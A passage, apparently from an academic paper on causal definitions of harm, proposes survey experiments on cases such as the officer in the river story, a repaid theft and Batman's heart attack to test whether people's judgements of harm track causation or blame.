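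Stories with identical equations, such as the killer with a backup and the officer in the shorter version of the river story, would be a good place to start. One group of participants could say whether the agent harmed the victim, and other groups whether he caused the death, was to blame, or acted wrongly. Asking about causation alone wouldn't be enough, because Richens and colleagues hold that an act can cause a bad outcome without being a harm. If most people say that the officer caused the death but most deny that he harmed the soldier, this would count against the causal definition. If most deny that he caused the death, the problem would be with Halpern's definition of causation.

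For the repaid theft, researchers could compare people's reactions when Alice takes Bob's money with their reactions when the wind blows it away. If people find the loss harmful only when Alice is responsible, Beckers and colleagues are right that blame explains the judgement of harm. If people find it harmful in both versions, H1 gives the wrong result when the default is one dollar.

A study of the heart attack case should use a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question. One group could rate how much the heart attack harmed Batman with the cannonball on its way, and a separate group could rate the harm with no cannonball. The causal definition implies that the two groups should give the same rating. If the ratings with the cannonball were well above zero but well below those without it, they would fit Hanna's suggestion that people have both kinds of harm in mind.
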